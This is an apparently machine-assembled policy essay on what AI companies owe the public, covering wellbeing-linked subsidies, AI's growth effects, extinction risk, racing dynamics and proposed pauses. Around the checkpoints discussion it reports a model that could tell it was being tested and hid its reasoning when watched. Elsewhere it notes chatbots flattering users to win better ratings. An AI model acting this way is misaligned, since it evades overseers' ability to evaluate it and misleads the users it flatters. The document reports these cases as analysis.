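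A lottery among would-be users also leaves out effects on everyone else. A translator who loses work to AI or a family living beside the data centre may never have used the product. To include them, researchers would have to compare whole towns or regions, which usually makes the results less precise.

They would also have to separate the effect of the product from the effect of the subsidy. If the company would have built the same product with private money, the public's £100 million did not make people any happier, however much they like the product.

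These problems are serious, but most of them also affect claims about jobs and growth, and governments still ask subsidised companies for jobs. Even if officials can't demand proof of a benefit, the contract could require the company to pay for an independent trial, agree on the method beforehand and publish the results whatever they are. A court could easily tell whether the company had done so, and over several years the government would learn which kinds of product deserve support.

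### Gaming the target

Companies that stand to lose money will look for the cheapest way to pass. The scheme gives them a reason to overpromise when competing for a subsidy, and to underpromise if they expect a penalty for missing the target. If the penalty is weak, subsidies will tend to go to the companies that exaggerate most. A government could solve part of this problem by setting the minimum gain itself.

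Companies could also influence the answers. A chatbot that flatters its users might get excellent ratings at the end of a conversation. Wachter and colleagues anticipate this by distinguishing happiness from the satisfaction of getting what one wants at a given moment. An independent body would have to choose the questions and the sample before the launch, include people who had stopped using the product, and ask again a year later. It should also use more than one measure, because a company that knows the only question will design its product around it. These precautions would make cheating harder but wouldn't prevent it entirely.

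### Whose idea of happiness

Many people will object that a government shouldn't decide what happiness is. The life-satisfaction question largely avoids this objection, because people judge their own lives by whatever standard they like. But officials who reward companies for promoting the three needs have adopted a particular theory of the good life.

Wachter and colleagues' treatment of relatedness shows how quickly this could become a practical dispute. They accept that people can partly meet their need for relatedness through one-sided relationships, including with fictional characters and with God. But they see relationships with chatbots mostly as a threat, because they think these reduce the opportunities for real human contact. A company that sells companion chatbots would cite the first point in its application, and an official would have to decide whether a chatbot friend is more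 like a fictional character or a substitute for human contact.

Relying on life satisfaction alone also has a drawback. *Happiness, Higher Wants, and Policy Evaluation* (Berggren, 2026) describes how education can raise people's expectations, so they judge their lives more critically and report lower satisfaction even though their lives have improved by a broader standard. An excellent AI tutor might therefore fail the test. Berggren recommends adding measures of expectations, meaning and personal growth, but somebody has to choose those measures, which raises the original objection again.

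The scheme can't completely avoid having a government decide what is good for people, but this problem isn't unique to happiness. *Respecting the subject in wellbeing public policy* (Fabian, Alexandrova and colleagues, 2023) argues that most proposals for wellbeing policy adopt the "social planner perspective" that already underlies conventional economic policy. A government that subsidises AI for the sake of growth has also made such a decision. The scheme would put the condition on companies that ask for public money and would not oblige anyone to use a product or to be happy. The people affected could also help choose the measures, and a government could let applicants pick from several, as long as they always included life satisfaction in their published results.

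### Whether companies would go elsewhere

A company might respond by building its data centre in a country with fewer requirements, but this threat is weaker than it sounds because the condition applies only to companies that want support. A company that refuses the condition can still sell its products in the EU and build there at its own expense. Some of what it wants, such as access to European health records or a site close to European customers, is also hard to find elsewhere.

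Some companies would still leave. PYMNTS's *Aligning Innovation and Better Regulation in Europe* (2026) summarises an argument that well-designed rules can help innovation by reducing uncertainty and setting common standards. That is plausible for rules in general, but it does not show that companies would accept a test whose metric and penalty nobody has yet specified. A company can plan for a known cost much more easily than for the risk of having to repay £100 million because of a survey result.

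If a company leaves because it can't show that its product would do people any good, the public loses little and keeps its money. It would be worse to lose a company that has a useful product but can't afford the test. If each response cost £10, a survey of 50,000 people would cost £500,000, which is 0.5% of a £100 million subsidy but 50% of a £1 million grant to a start-up. A happiness condition would therefore need to apply only to subsidies above a minimum size, as the child-care plan requirement in the US CHIPS Act does.

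## The case that economic growth is the public's return

Defenders of growth would say that if AI makes the economy bigger, the public already gets its return through wages, cheaper services and tax revenue. They would see no need to survey 50,000 chatbot users to find out whether the product made them happier.

### What growth pays for

The Oxford economist Ian Goldin writes in an October 2026 Korea Times column, *From AI boom to economic bust*, that when an economy stagnates, its government can meet urgent new demands, such as defence, only by cutting social security or other public services. Debts are already high, and voters dislike tax rises. Goldin makes this case for growth even though he doubts that AI will bring a boom. Carl Benedikt Frey, who works at the same institute as Mittelstadt and Wachter, told a World Economic Forum podcast that an economy without growth eventually becomes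 a zero-sum game, in which people can only get richer at someone else's expense.

Even modest growth from AI could raise substantial tax revenue for public services. Suppose an economy produces £3 trillion a year, roughly what Britain does, and the government takes 36% of it in tax. In December 2026 the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, estimated that AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth. If output growth rose by the same amount, after ten years the economy would be 2% to 6% larger than without AI, and the government would collect an extra £22 billion to £67 billion a year at unchanged tax rates.

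It would pay for fewer than the total suggests, though, because hospitals have to raise nurses' pay when pay rises elsewhere, and many state pensions rise with earnings. Goldin adds that AI's earliest benefits will probably include longer lives for people with chronic diseases, which increases the cost of pensions and care. Still, populations are ageing with or without AI, and a government with more revenue can cope with that better.

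Growth is a priority for the British government, as ICAEW's *Is AI the cure for economic stagnation?* (2025) notes. When the government launched its AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025, it said, citing the International Monetary Fund, that AI could raise productivity by as much as 1.5 percentage points a year if Britain fully embraced it. The government said these gains could be worth up to £47 billion a year on average over a decade. The OECD now expects the British economy to grow by only 1.2% in 2027, according to The Business Times' *OECD lifts global growth forecasts as economy weathers energy shock*.

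### What users gain

A second argument is that inventors keep very little of the value they create, because competitors copy good ideas and prices fall. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the United States had captured about 2% of the total benefit of their innovations since 1948, and that most of the rest had gone to consumers.

This seems to be happening with AI. Stanford University estimates that the cost of running a model at a given level of performance fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, according to The National's *Bubble or not, here are five predictions* (2026). In *After the Bubble Bursts*, the economist Paul Krugman doubts that the companies spending heavily on AI will capture enough of the benefits to recover their money. That would be bad for shareholders but fairly good for users. On this view, the public has done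 better out of AI than investors have, which weakens the case for renegotiating on the public's behalf.

But Nordhaus's figure is an average for half a century of inventions, and a company whose model nobody can copy could keep much more than 2%. The figure also leaves out harm to people who don't use the product, such as a household next to a data centre.

The OECD's survey of nearly 70,000 adults suggests that the popularity of generative AI settles little, because people can find a chatbot useful and still dread what it will do to their jobs. In most of the larger economies surveyed, 60% to 75% of adults use generative AI at least occasionally. Yet nearly 60% of people in the United States, Britain and Canada are more concerned than enthusiastic about it, according to the OECD's report, quoted in Common Dreams' *‘A Pretty Doom and Gloom Scenario’*.

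### Rivals abroad

The European Commission argues that Europe needs the Digital Omnibus, a package that would lighten EU digital rules, because it is falling behind. Jaeger (2026), in *The European Commission's Digital Package*, quotes the Commission's aim "to boost tech competitiveness and save money for EU businesses". The worry is that if strict rules stop European companies from building AI, Europeans will use American or Chinese AI anyway, and the jobs, tax revenue and influence will go abroad.

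The package draws on Mario Draghi's September 2024 report, in which he blamed red tape and fragmented rules for part of Europe's decline relative to the United States. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen then told her commissioners to cut administrative burdens by at least 25%, and by 35% for small and medium-sized companies, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Thrown under the omnibus*. When negotiators agreed on the part of the package on AI rules, she said it would make life simpler for innovators and strengthen protections for citizens.

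The direct savings are small. Reporter.gr's *Φον Ντερ Λάιεν για συμφωνία «Digital Omnibus»* gives the EU's estimate for the AI rules as up to €433 million, or slightly less than €1 per person in the EU. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €22b red tape cuts as single market focus deepens* (2026) reports savings of over €22 billion a year, but that figure covers all twelve of the Commission's omnibus packages and other simplification, most of which has nothing to do with AI. The case therefore depends on what companies would build under lighter rules, which is much harder to estimate than the cost of paperwork.

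The European Council on Foreign Relations accepts that overlapping rules take up European companies' time and money, but denies that regulation is the main reason for the innovation gap. It blames barriers between national markets and the flow of European savings and skills to the United States. EU rules also apply to American companies that sell in Europe, so weakening them helps European companies' American rivals too. The Commission's best answer is that a fixed compliance cost burdens a small company far more than it burdens Google. That is a good reason to simplify forms and merge duplicate reports, but a poor reason to remove a protection. Supramundane Agency's *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* (2026) finds that only a few of the package's data provisions simplify anything. It argues that unclear rules favour the big incumbents, which can withstand the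 uncertainty.

### What the statistics show so far

American workers' productivity is growing, but not unusually fast. In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in US businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to preliminary figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, which is faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle and the same as the average since 1947.

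Productivity growth has recovered to a normal rate, but neither optimists nor sceptics can say how much of it is due to AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has just raised its figures for 2024 and 2025 by 0.2 percentage points each, which is as large as the low end of the OECD's estimate for AI's entire contribution. An effect of that size could be in the data without anyone being able to detect it.

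The OECD's 0.2 to 0.6 points are also potential gains. Nairametrics' *AI use at work remains below 10% despite global adoption surge* (2026) reports that the OECD based them on adoption to date and doesn't yet see them fully in economic data. Fewer than 10% of people use AI for work every day. Large companies' lead in adoption over small ones grew from 23 percentage points in 2023 to 35 in 2025. Speeding up one task does little for a business when the next task is still slow, and the OECD's chief economist says in The Straits Times' *OECD hikes global growth outlook despite energy shock* that most companies that have adopted AI haven't reorganised their work around it.

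There is good evidence that AI brings productivity gains on single tasks, and the OECD's *Productivity growth in a challenging global environment* contrasts this with the difficulty of finding a clear effect in national statistics. A clear effect is also hard to find in company surveys. Storm (2026), in *Russell's Teapot*, cites a survey of 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, about 80% of which reported no measurable effect on employment or productivity over three years. Storm concludes that the gains will stay small because workers have to check AI's output and fix its mistakes. The survey is decent evidence about the recent past but weaker evidence about the future, since it mostly covers years when AI was much less capable. Storm's forecast also relies on the claim that language models cannot reason, which is hard to defend about systems that have solved mathematical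 problems open for decades.

Mass unemployment hasn't appeared either. Hours worked in US businesses rose slightly over the year. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2026) reports that, across the OECD, occupations at the highest risk of automation account for about 27% of employment, yet employment has grown in the occupations most exposed to AI. IMF head Kristalina Georgieva calls the effect on jobs a slow-moving tsunami that will reach about 40% of them worldwide. Her figure, in The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), includes jobs that AI improves, makes worse or eliminates, so it is not a forecast of how many people will be out of work.

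### The building boom

AI is already adding to growth in another way, through investment. When a company builds a data centre, the construction counts towards that year's GDP (gross domestic product, the value of everything an economy produces) even if nobody ever makes good use of the building. The research firm Gartner expects the world to spend $2.7 trillion on AI in 2026, almost 50% more than in 2025. American investment in digital technology is well above its dot-com peak as a share of GDP.

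The country that pays for a data centre doesn't get all of this growth, because it imports much of the equipment. The IMF expects imports to offset the boost to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth*. Almost two-thirds of the extra trade in computing hardware comes from Taiwan and South Korea, so when a European government subsidises a data centre, part of the money goes to chip factories in Asia.

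Construction spending also ends once the data centres are built. A lasting gain requires people to produce more with them, and the IMF says in Business Standard's *Global economy nears limits of resilience as energy squeeze persists* that whether they will "remains to be seen". Investors are nervous about this. On 5 November the Nasdaq, a technology-heavy American stock index, fell by 5.5%. Krugman thinks that if AI is a bubble, its bursting will almost surely cause a recession. The OECD's modelling finds that a stock market slump combined with dearer energy would cut world growth by 0.7 percentage points in 2027 and 0.6 in 2028. Only part of that loss would be due to AI, but the total equals at least two years of the productivity gains that the OECD thinks AI could bring.

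The National replies that the dot-com crash wiped out trillions of dollars, but the internet went on to transform almost every industry. That is right about the technology, but it would be little comfort to somebody who retired in the year of the crash.

### Goldin's arithmetic and Amodei's forecast

Amodei has predicted that American growth will rise from about 2% a year to between 10% and 15%, and Elon Musk expects more than 4% as early as next year, according to Goldin, who calls such hopes "an illusion, if not a delusion". Goldin thinks AI could greatly raise productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, which make up about 20% of the American and British economies, but will do little for care work, construction or hospitality. If productivity doubles in that 20% and stays the same elsewhere, total output becomes

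0.8 + (0.2 × 2) = 1.2

times what it was. That is a rise of 20%, and it happens once. Spread over ten years it comes to about 1.8% a year, since 1.018 multiplied by itself ten times is roughly 1.2.

The 1.8% a year that Goldin presents as a disappointment is at least three times the OECD's estimate. Added to the usual 2%, it would bring American growth to nearly 4% a year for a decade, which most finance ministers would consider very good. It is still far below Amodei's range. The table shows how the result changes with the share of the economy that AI affects and the size of the gain there.

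| Share of the economy affected | Productivity there after ten years | Rise in total output | Extra growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 times | 20% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 2 times | 50% | 4.1% |
| 100% | 2 times | 100% | 7.2% |
| 20% | 9 times | 160% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 4 times | 300% | 14.9% |

If productivity doubled in every job in the country within ten years, growth would be about 9.3% a year, including the ordinary 2%. That is just below the low end of Amodei's range.

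Goldin's list of sectors looks too short because it leaves out software and scientific research, where AI is already useful, and much of the office work in hospitals and government. The bigger disagreement is about whether the gain happens only once. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* attributes the spread of forecasts largely to this. The high forecasts assume artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can, and that it will then improve itself and keep speeding up invention. The low ones assume that slow adoption and limited demand will keep gains gradual, and they consider only models of roughly GPT-4's ability, which are now long out of date. *Miracle or Myth?*, an earlier OECD working paper, put the gain at 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year, almost the same as the OECD's December 2026 estimate, although the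 models have improved enormously in between.

Both calculations depend on demand. Goldin's 20% assumes that people will buy twice as many manufactured goods and twice as much legal advice and banking. If they want no more than before, those sectors need only half their workers. Total output then rises by 10% if the other half find equally productive work elsewhere, and doesn't rise at all if they find none. Hardly anyone wants nine times as much banking, so the ninefold gain in the table is even less plausible.

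In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, Frey expects AI to do less for productivity than computers did because of a bottleneck that earlier digital tools largely avoided, not because of any weakness in the technology. Official forecasts are currently much closer to Frey's view than to Amodei's. The OECD expects American growth of 2.5% in 2026, 2.4% in 2027 and 2.2% in 2028. Those forecasts would be badly wrong if AI soon began to do most research by itself, which the people who build it think might happen.

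### Who gets the growth

A bigger economy doesn't guarantee that the people who paid towards it get more. American productivity rose by 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, but hourly pay rose by only 1.0% after inflation. Workers received 53.0% of output, the lowest share since the Bureau of Labor Statistics series began in 1947. The share was falling long before ChatGPT, so AI can't be the main cause. But if AI pushes it down further, the argument about hospitals and pensions weakens, because governments raise much of their money by taxing wages.

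Amodei has said that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and that he would bet against new jobs fully making up for the losses (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Someone who believes his forecasts for both growth and jobs should expect the economy to grow very fast while many graduates can't find a first job.

The usual reply is that a richer country can compensate the losers and still leave the winners better off. This is true, and a strong reason not to give up growth. But the government has to tax the winners to do it, and the largest American technology companies have so far been good at avoiding tax. The reply therefore supports treating growth as the public's return only if some of the gains are redistributed.

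### What GDP leaves out

The best-known criticism of growth figures comes from a commission set up by French President Nicolas Sarkozy in 2008 and led by the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi. Its 2009 report argued that GDP mainly measures market production and that governments wrongly treat it as a measure of wellbeing. Average income can rise while most people become poorer if the rich gain enough. A traffic jam can raise GDP because drivers burn more petrol. GDP also largely ignores unpaid work at home and the depletion of natural resources.

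AI makes some of these problems worse. GDP hardly changes when a free chatbot saves somebody an hour of filling in forms, but it includes what a household spends on protection against AI-assisted scams. If users gain far more than inventors capture, much of that benefit will never appear in the growth figures, so neither defenders of growth nor their critics can use those figures to show whether the public has had its return.

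Defenders can reply that Stiglitz, Sen and Fitoussi did not propose abolishing GDP, and that GDP has practical advantages over a happiness target. Statisticians with no stake in the industry calculate it every quarter, and no single AI company can easily inflate it. It is a good guide to whether a government will be able to afford its hospitals. But to judge whether AI has made people's lives better, a government needs a different measure, such as the life-satisfaction surveys that would be part of a wellbeing condition.

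### Whether growth itself is the danger

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* goes much further, arguing that developing advanced AI in an economy organised around endless growth makes the technology more dangerous, because competition, profit and speed all work against safety. It also predicts that explosive growth would be catastrophic for the environment even with cleaner technology, because people tend to use the resources they save to produce and consume more. It adds that extra income does little for people's wellbeing once their needs are met. It therefore proposes that rich countries aim for enough instead of as much as possible, with caps on resource use.

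The point about incentives is convincing. Amodei and other company leaders have said that competition makes it hard for any one company to slow down. The paper also claims that an AI built in such an economy would be trained to pursue exponential growth as its goal, but that doesn't follow. Developers train a model to predict text and complete tasks, and they don't include a country's economic policy in its instructions.

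Defenders of growth can fairly reply on income too that a comfortable person may get little from a second car but a lot from a hip replacement, and growth helps pay for both. They can add that governments race for reasons other than profit. The United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads without expecting to profit from them, and a country that gave up growth would still worry about a rival's AI. If Frey is right about zero-sum politics, such a country might also find it harder to cooperate with anyone. None of these arguments requires governments to let companies build AI as fast as they can. A government could want growth as much as Amodei does and still make companies wait until their models are safe, since a delay of a year or two is short compared with the decades of faster growth that would follow.

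## What the companies' warnings of extinction call for

Under a wellbeing condition, a company launches its product, and researchers find out later whether it made people happier. If the danger is extinction, the check has to come before the launch. People who take the companies' warnings literally therefore usually start with a different demand than Mittelstadt and Wachter do. They want companies to slow down, or to stop building more powerful AI, until someone can show that it is safe.

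Company leaders partly agree, but they say it would not help for one company to stop alone. Other critics think the warnings mostly help the industry and would prefer that people stop repeating them.

### Safety before any benefit

Richard Hermer, the British government's former attorney general, argued in *When AI is subject to less regulation than your fridge* (October 2026) that companies should slow down until it is clear they can manage the risks. He had spent more of his two years in office on national security than on anything else, and he thought AI was a danger of a different magnitude. He pointed out that nobody would let a manufacturer sell a toaster with a 10% chance of electrocuting its owner.

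The toaster comparison shows why a 10% risk is large. It is less useful for deciding policy, because engineers can test a thousand toasters and count the failures, whereas Hubinger's "more than 10 per cent" is a judgement about machines that nobody has built yet. Hermer accepts that the precise degree of risk is unknown. But his case is stronger because people can't choose whether to be exposed to frontier AI, as they can choose whether to buy a toaster.

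A rough calculation shows how badly a wellbeing condition would cope with a risk of that size. Suppose a woman rates her life at 7 out of 10, and AI has a probability p of killing her. If death costs her all 7 points, then to break even she needs a gain, for the rest of her life if she survives, of

7 × p ÷ (1 − p)

points. At 10% that is nearly 0.8 points. The £100 million subsidy in the earlier example needed a gain of only 0.05 points, for a single year. At a risk of 0.1% she would need less than 0.01 points. This is a crude way to value a life, and it leaves out everybody who would never be born, but it shows why people who believe Hubinger have little interest in happier chatbot users.

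The best objection to slowing down is that more people would die before advanced AI could save them. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, which is a generous assumption, a year's delay would lead to 30 million more deaths, or about 0.4% of the world's population. The delay would therefore save more lives than it loses if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points. Somebody who puts the entire risk at 0.1% should refuse the delay, but somebody who agrees with Hubinger should accept it if researchers could use the year to remove more than a twenty-fifth of the danger.

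The actual loss from a delay would probably be smaller, because people could keep using the AI they already have. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* makes this point and describes two ways to slow the development of more powerful AI. Under checkpoints, a company whose model reached a dangerous level of ability would have to prove that it could control the model before making it more powerful. Under a speed limit, governments would cap the computing power that goes into a single model and raise the cap slowly.

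Checkpoints have the advantage that a company that could prove its model safe would hardly have to wait, but they depend on tests that currently don't work very well. When outside testers examined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the model could tell about half the time that it was in a test, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't say whether the model was safe, and the company released it anyway. A speed limit doesn't require judging each model, but engineers keep finding ways to do more with the same computing power.

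Eli Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants to go further. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, he proposes pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then trying very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing the lead. He thinks it will take many years to make the risk very small. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes the group's preferred version, a pause of a couple of years by the United States and China, and argues that existing AI could support years of growth in the meantime.

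On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), the signers accuse Anthropic of undercutting its own safety pledges, lobbying for self-serving rules and racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. The organisers say in Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* that more than 1,000 people have signed, including Nobel laureates.

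Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the statement's signers include supporters of faster AI progress. Its main charge is hypocrisy, which people can make without agreeing on how fast AI should advance. The statement is therefore weaker evidence of support for a slowdown than the number of signatures suggests. Like the Oxford argument, it holds a company to its own words, but Mittelstadt and Wachter go on to ask for a return, while the signers want people to reject the company's bid for power.

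Hermer agrees with Mittelstadt and Wachter more than his toaster example suggests. Besides extinction, he worries that AI will deprive billions of people of control over their lives, with consequences for human happiness, and he wants the public to have a say in how AI develops. He differs from them mainly in what he would do first. His demand also doesn't depend on who paid for the technology, so it applies to companies that have never had a subsidy. Withholding a grant would do little to slow Anthropic, which raised more than $81 billion when it sold its shares.

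### Why companies say they can't stop alone

Coxon wrote that the warnings were "not a marketing stunt" in a post reprinted in LBC's *Tech giants pledge action after AI chief urges slowdown* (2026). Samuel Marks, who still works on safety at Anthropic, added that more senior employees are generally more concerned, according to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*. If that is true, it raises the obvious question of why they keep going.

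The companies cite competition as their reason for continuing to build AI that they warn could cause extinction. The July statement "Pacing the Frontier" made the same point, and 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies had signed it when Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said he worries about losing control of AI, but he says the company is pursuing recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier (Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81*).

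In its 2023 safety policy, Anthropic committed to pause development if its models became too capable for it to keep safe, whatever its rivals did. It dropped the commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that such promises no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*).

Companies could all end up racing even if they would all prefer that everyone slow down. Suppose, for example, that companies A and B compete for a market worth 10 points. At equal speeds they get 5 each. If only one races, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. Racing also endangers everyone, including the people who run both companies, so A and B each subtract 2 points for every company that races. The first number in each cell is A's result and the second is B's.

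| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| **A races** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

If company B slows down, company A gets 6 points by racing and 5 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 1 point by racing and 0 by slowing down. So A races either way, and B does the same. Each gets 1 point, when both could have had 5 by slowing down. A penalty of more than 1 point for racing solves this prisoner's dilemma, while a promise to slow down doesn't, because each company gains by breaking it.

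The result depends on how much danger each company thinks it adds. If each racing company lowered everyone's score by 4 points instead of 2, A would do better by slowing even if B raced. A company that keeps racing must therefore think either that its lead is worth more than the danger it adds, or that it adds little danger. Amodei (2026) takes the second view in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He thinks Anthropic can make the total danger smaller than it would be without the company by showing others how to build AI carefully.

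One reckless company might also be nearly as dangerous as two. Suppose a single racer lowers everyone's score by 4 points and a second lowers it by only 1 more. If B slows, A now gets 5 by slowing and only 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by racing and −2 by slowing. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. It is much easier to solve, because each company is willing to slow down once it is sure the other will. Outside inspectors who could confirm that the other company is slowing down might be enough, without any fine.

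Altman and Musk both welcomed Amodei's call to slow down, which is weak evidence that the companies are in a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Agreeing in public commits a company to nothing, and a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also like its rivals to believe that it was about to slow down. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. His answer would be informative, since he has said that pausing is undesirable partly because AI will bring great benefits, and this objection would remain even if every rival stopped.

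An agreement between companies to slow down may also breach antitrust law. In September six American AI companies signed a White House accord under which they will meet regularly to set safety standards. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* suggests that the accord could serve as the permission companies need to cooperate.

### The race with China

The argument about rivals applies to countries too. Amodei says authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, and that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If that lead can't be lengthened, American companies would lose it by pausing for a year or two.

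The American lead over China probably isn't fixed, because Chinese companies learn a great deal from American models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares them to cyclists riding behind a leader, who save energy because they face less wind. It estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow so closely. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, their Chinese rivals would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on American computing power would shrink the lead more, but probably wouldn't eliminate it.

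This seriously weakens the argument that the United States can't slow down at all without China, but it doesn't show that the United States could stop for many years, which is why Lifland wants a deal. Neither government seemed keen on one in September. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump answered Amodei's first essay with "whoever wins AI wins", while China's Global Times called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

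### Amodei's essays and the six-week delay

In his September essay, Amodei explains why he wants to slow down now, though he thought a pause made little sense in 2023. Models then were too weak to deceive anybody or carry out a cyberattack, so studying their safety would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from today's models. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

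His second essay, published on 30 November, proposes laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, and limits on both self-improvement and the general pace of development. It also announces that Anthropic will delay pretraining its next model, planned for November, by six weeks or more, until January, to strengthen its security and alignment work. No particular incident prompted the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, and Amodei says the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January.

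Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project modelled the delay and found that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. Other companies carry on in the meantime, and so does Anthropic's smaller-scale research. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, since Anthropic is delayed by six weeks while the world gains two or three days. Anthropic therefore loses between 14 and 21 days for each day gained, which is the bad outcome in the payoff table, where one company slows and the other doesn't.

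Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build more capable ones, and Amodei wants every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026) tested these rules in the AI Futures Project's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. In the model, a 14-day wait postponed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The waits have a larger effect than the single training delay, presumably because they apply to every new model. Their effect is limited because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Even the 60-day rule would add only about a third of the minimum extra time that Amodei thinks would make a big difference.

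These numbers come from one model, built by people who want a much bigger slowdown, and the exact values are not very reliable. But better assumptions would be unlikely to turn three days into a year. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared the September plan to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 to 50 km/h. After reading the November essay, he changed the 50 to 85, and he thinks the driver should stop the car.

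Nobody outside Anthropic can easily confirm the delay either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that no outsider saw the original November date, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. In October, Anthropic had already listed a delay of "more than a month" among the risks it disclosed to investors buying its shares. A false statement to investors could have legal consequences, so the delay is probably real.

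Anthropic's best defence is what Amodei calls the "Race to the Top". When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best if Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year ago. OpenAI did copy Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators, which gives the defence some support, but for it to succeed, better practices would still have to spread faster than the danger grows.

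The companies' reply is awkward for Mittelstadt and Wachter, because if rivals force each company to take risks it would rather avoid, they also give it a reason to resist any burdensome condition that applies to it alone. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but still thinks that someone whose company is ahead shouldn't decide how fast the whole industry develops AI. Mittelstadt and Wachter could agree with that conclusion.

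### Whether the warnings serve the industry

Cigarette companies responded to evidence that smoking was deadly by asking for more research. Writing for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* that AI executives use a better tactic. He says they play up enormous future dangers to make discrimination, deepfakes and other present harms look small, and to make it seem that only the people who built the technology can control it. He notes that executives, including Musk, called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023 but didn't observe it themselves. That September, von der Leyen repeated the warning about extinction and, a few seconds later, praised the industry's voluntary rules.

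This shows that the warnings reached politicians, but it is weak evidence of a strategy. The prisoner's dilemma also explains why people who sincerely want a moratorium might not observe one alone. Kayser-Bril thinks a secret plan is less likely than executives noticing that the story worked and repeating it. He adds that the nuclear industry always played down its catastrophic risks, which suggests that frightening people is not generally good for business. But a reactor's danger doesn't make it better at producing electricity, whereas an AI that could take over the internet must be very capable, so warning about it may help AI companies sell their products.

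There is better evidence that companies have tried to use the alarm to their advantage. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the US government's AI testing centre, told the Associated Press (*Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety*, 2026) that the companies want to set their own auditing rules and pick their own evaluators, and aren't asking for more oversight from his former agency. Stosz now works for one of the evaluators, so he has an interest too. An investment analyst in the same report expects the biggest companies to use safety as a "moat" against smaller competitors.

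Anthropic also circulated a draft federal bill that would have overridden important state laws on AI. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz judged its enforcement weaker than an existing compromise bill's. A company motivated only by fear of AI would have no obvious reason to prefer weak enforcement. But one legal commentator thought the bill pretty reasonable, because a hostile president could misuse stronger powers. In his November essay, Amodei writes that federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further.

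The New Republic's *Someone Should Maybe Do Something About the AI Apocalypse, Right?* argues that talk of doom excites investors and calls it curious that the September warnings came shortly before Anthropic sold its shares. Anthropic's share price rose by 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the training delay. But index funds had to buy the shares that day, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to the announcement.

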